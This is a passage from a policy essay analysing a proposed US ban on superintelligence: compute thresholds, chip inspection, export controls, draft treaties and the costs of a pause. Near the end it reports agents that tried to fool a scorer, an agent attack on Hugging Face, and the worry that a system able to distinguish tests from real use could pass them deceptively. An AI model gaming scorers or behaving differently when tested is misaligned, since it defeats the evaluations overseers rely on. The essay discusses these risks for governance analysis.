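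Whether that "greatly" accelerates research depends on both arithmetic and opinion. If agents took over 46 percent of all the work and did it instantly, while the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.85 times as fast. The true gain must be smaller, because the 46 percent covers only tasks researchers chose to hand over, people have to check the results, and experiments take time to run. Yet METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

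A legislator could write the ban in several ways:

- **By capability.** The bill's precursor clause forbids a system that can automate AI research. But the model that repairs a shop's website can also repair training code, so this clause would catch ordinary coding assistants.
- **By use.** A developer could use AI to write code but could not let agents choose experiments, run them and build the results into the next model without human approval. Coding help stays legal. The obvious way round it is a researcher who approves 200 experiments a day without reading them.
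- **By outcome.** The law could set a maximum rate of progress. Officials would discover a breach only afterwards, and a clever idea from a human researcher might cause one.
- **By computing power.** The law could cap how much computing a developer's agents may spend on AI research.

The use ban combined with a computing cap looks the most workable. Developers already meter what their agents use, and OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year per researcher, which would be hard to hide in a company's accounts. Outside inspectors would need access to those accounts. Because research happens on private computers, they would also need protected whistleblowers and, after the Hugging Face break-in, logs that nobody inside the company could edit.

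### Counting chips

Training a model is easier to detect than research on it, because training takes many specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are a better target for regulators than data or algorithms. Officials can detect large numbers of chips, count them and deny them to particular buyers, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

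How visible a training run is depends on its size. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁵ operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours. The figures below for the thresholds in three proposals assume 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Operations | Where the threshold appears | H100 chips needed for a 90-day run | Power | Rent |
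|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | A 2025 draft treaty, as a ban | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | The Sanders-Casar pause | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, to define advanced AI | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $139 million |

A campus that draws a thousand megawatts is easy to spot, but a training run at the bill's threshold would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre, and newer chips would need even less space. An inspector would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Sanders had earlier proposed a less targeted way to control computing power, a moratorium on AI data centres, in the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

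Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspection might work. Manufacturers would report who bought each chip. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check that the stored fingerprints match the records, without having to copy the model.

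Random checks can detect a forbidden run by examining only a small share of chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips, and a developer secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 60 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 5,000 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. But the sample includes only registered chips, so a developer could evade the checks with one smuggled shipment. Most chips now in use also lack the features these checks require.

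A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than half the bill's threshold. The limit would have to keep falling to cover equally capable models, just as the encryption limits should have kept rising, and each cut would subject more universities and small firms to it.

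### What export controls have achieved

The United States has used the chip choke point against China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions that the rules allowed. Officials restricted those a year later, and Nvidia designed another slower chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, if the government got a quarter of the revenue.

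The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could simultaneously carry out more than 40 runs at the bill's threshold, though smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth of chips.

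The controls still seem to have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The shortage also led DeepSeek to economise. It reported training its V3 model that year on 2,048 of the slower chips for about $5.6 million, excluding the cost of earlier experiments. Like the restrictions on encryption and methamphetamine ingredients, the chip controls delayed the people they were aimed at and gave them a reason to find another route. The length of the delay is uncertain because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips.

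Controls on model weights have almost no track record. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, since anyone could already download them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, when companies were due to start complying. A set of weights is a file that fits on a few hard drives, so the rule would have had the same weakness as the controls on PGP. Protecting the file from theft is more useful.

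Sanders and Casar would make export controls part of a policy to stop superintelligence "anywhere in the world". That goal is far harder to achieve than an advantage in trade, because a control that slows a rival by a year may succeed in a trade contest but doesn't enforce a permanent ban.

### When better software replaces chips

Chip controls would matter least if AI research became automated. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the British research group Forethought, examines whether AI systems could improve their own software so quickly that progress would no longer depend on new chips. It argues that soon after such systems exist, a developer could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

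If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress could speed up or fade out, depending on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers multiply. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research done per month, and the first doubling takes five months. If each doubling requires the total research done so far to grow by 41 percent, the next two take three and a half and two and a half months, so progress speeds up. If total research has to quadruple each time, the next two take 10 and 20 months, and progress fades out. Researchers have only rough estimates of how much total research must grow for each doubling, mostly from periods when humans did the work.

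If recursive self-improvement could produce a dangerous model on chips that inspectors had already approved, counting chips would do little to help them detect it. This is the best argument for banning recursive self-improvement separately. If a dangerous model would instead require more chips or a larger training run, chip controls and a training threshold would provide most of the protection, and the separate ban would add little except trouble for programmers.

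### Getting rivals to agree

The bill looks weakest on foreign cooperation. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies asked the UN Security Council for controls, but the United States rejected new global structures. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) covers the companies' appeal alongside the bill. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the General Assembly he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders urged him to negotiate limits, including a ban, with Xi Jinping, who was in Washington that week. The bill would require the new department and the State Department to seek such agreements, but it would start the American pause without waiting for them.

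Opponents say that a pause by one country hands the lead to another. Estimates put open models, most of the best of which are Chinese, four to eight months behind the American frontier, and building a cabinet department would probably take longer than that. But followers learn much from leaders by copying published methods and training on the leaders' output, so they might also slow down if the frontier stopped moving. Trump also said that the United States led China "by a lot". If he is right, there is more room for a short pause than his policy reflects.

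Several groups have published designs for an agreement. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years, along with AI that improves other AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a more detailed draft treaty in November 2025. It would:

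- forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and require developers to declare runs above 10²² and accept monitoring
- bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into registered, monitored sites
- restrict research into more efficient training methods, because these would undermine the other limits

The low threshold of 16 chips would make cheating slow, because even 16 H100s would need about five years to carry out a training run of 10²⁴ operations, and a smaller hidden cluster would need longer. Enforcing it would require inspections at a great many universities and ordinary firms. The research restriction is harder to defend and to enforce, since a better training method may be a few lines of mathematics. Encryption controls had the same problem with published knowledge.

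Verification could rely on more than the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several layers at once. Many of the devices do not yet exist or have not been tested against a determined state, and the paper warns that the system needs safeguards against abuse of power.

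These designs could include a ban on trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol does. A chip agreement between the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could deny supplies to countries that refused inspection. It would not bind China, which makes some of its own chips, unless China agreed. Companies could also profit from substitutes for the chemicals the Protocol restricted, whereas nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would satisfy a government that expects to win a war with it. The United States and China might each care more about being sure that the other does not have superintelligence than about having it. Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections, which would begin to provide that assurance.

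### What a pause would cost

ITIF (2026), a think tank that favours technological innovation, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific work and lower costs for families. Models below the threshold could still help with much of this, as could existing models if the precursor clause did not cover them. The ban would prevent the benefits that only stronger systems could provide.

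Whether a ban would save lives overall depends on how much it lowers the chance of disaster. As a rough illustration, suppose stronger AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A two-year pause would then mean two million more deaths. If the disaster would kill everyone, about eight billion people, the pause breaks even when it lowers the chance by 2 million ÷ 8 billion, or one in 4,000. A 50-year ban would mean 50 million more deaths and would have to lower the chance by one in 160. Many experts put the risk itself well above both figures, but to break even, a ban must *reduce* the risk by that much. If other countries carry on at the same speed, it might not reduce the risk at all, and the delay would lead to deaths without making anyone safer.

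Supporters reply that ordinary policy cannot handle a mistake of this kind. Drug law could improve after each disaster because society survived it, but there might be no second attempt after a system disempowers humanity. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot". Fortune reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had needed more time to catch up on safety, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, but that is not an endorsement of a ban.

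The reply to the argument from irreversibility is that developers can learn from weaker systems. The Hugging Face attack did no lasting harm to humanity and taught investigators much about how agents cooperate. Gans makes a similar argument for faster adoption. The reply holds only as long as weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. The agents in July were already trying to fool a scorer, and a system that can tell a test from real use, and has a reason to pass the test, may give testers no warning.

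Opponents also fear concentrated power. A department that reviews every developer's plans and decides who gets a charter would hold the industry's most valuable secrets, and a president could use it to reward friends. If a ban exempted the armed forces, the only body allowed to build the most dangerous system would be the one most likely to use it as a weapon. Supporters answer that a handful of executives now make these decisions without having to explain them to anyone. Court appeals and published reasons for each decision would reduce the danger from the department, but no procedure would make a military exemption safe.

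Much of the disagreement is over permanence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has called for an AI agency since 2023, opposes the bill for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people know much more about regulation and keeping AI under control, but he rejects a permanent ban by one country. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, which gathered more than 100,000 signatures, took a position between a temporary pause and a permanent ban. It called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

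Requiring scientists to agree before the ban is lifted also makes it harder to lift by accident than a ban that ends when a department has hired its staff. The weakness of this condition is that somebody must decide when scientists agree, and the scientists who know most about the strongest systems work for the companies that want to build them.
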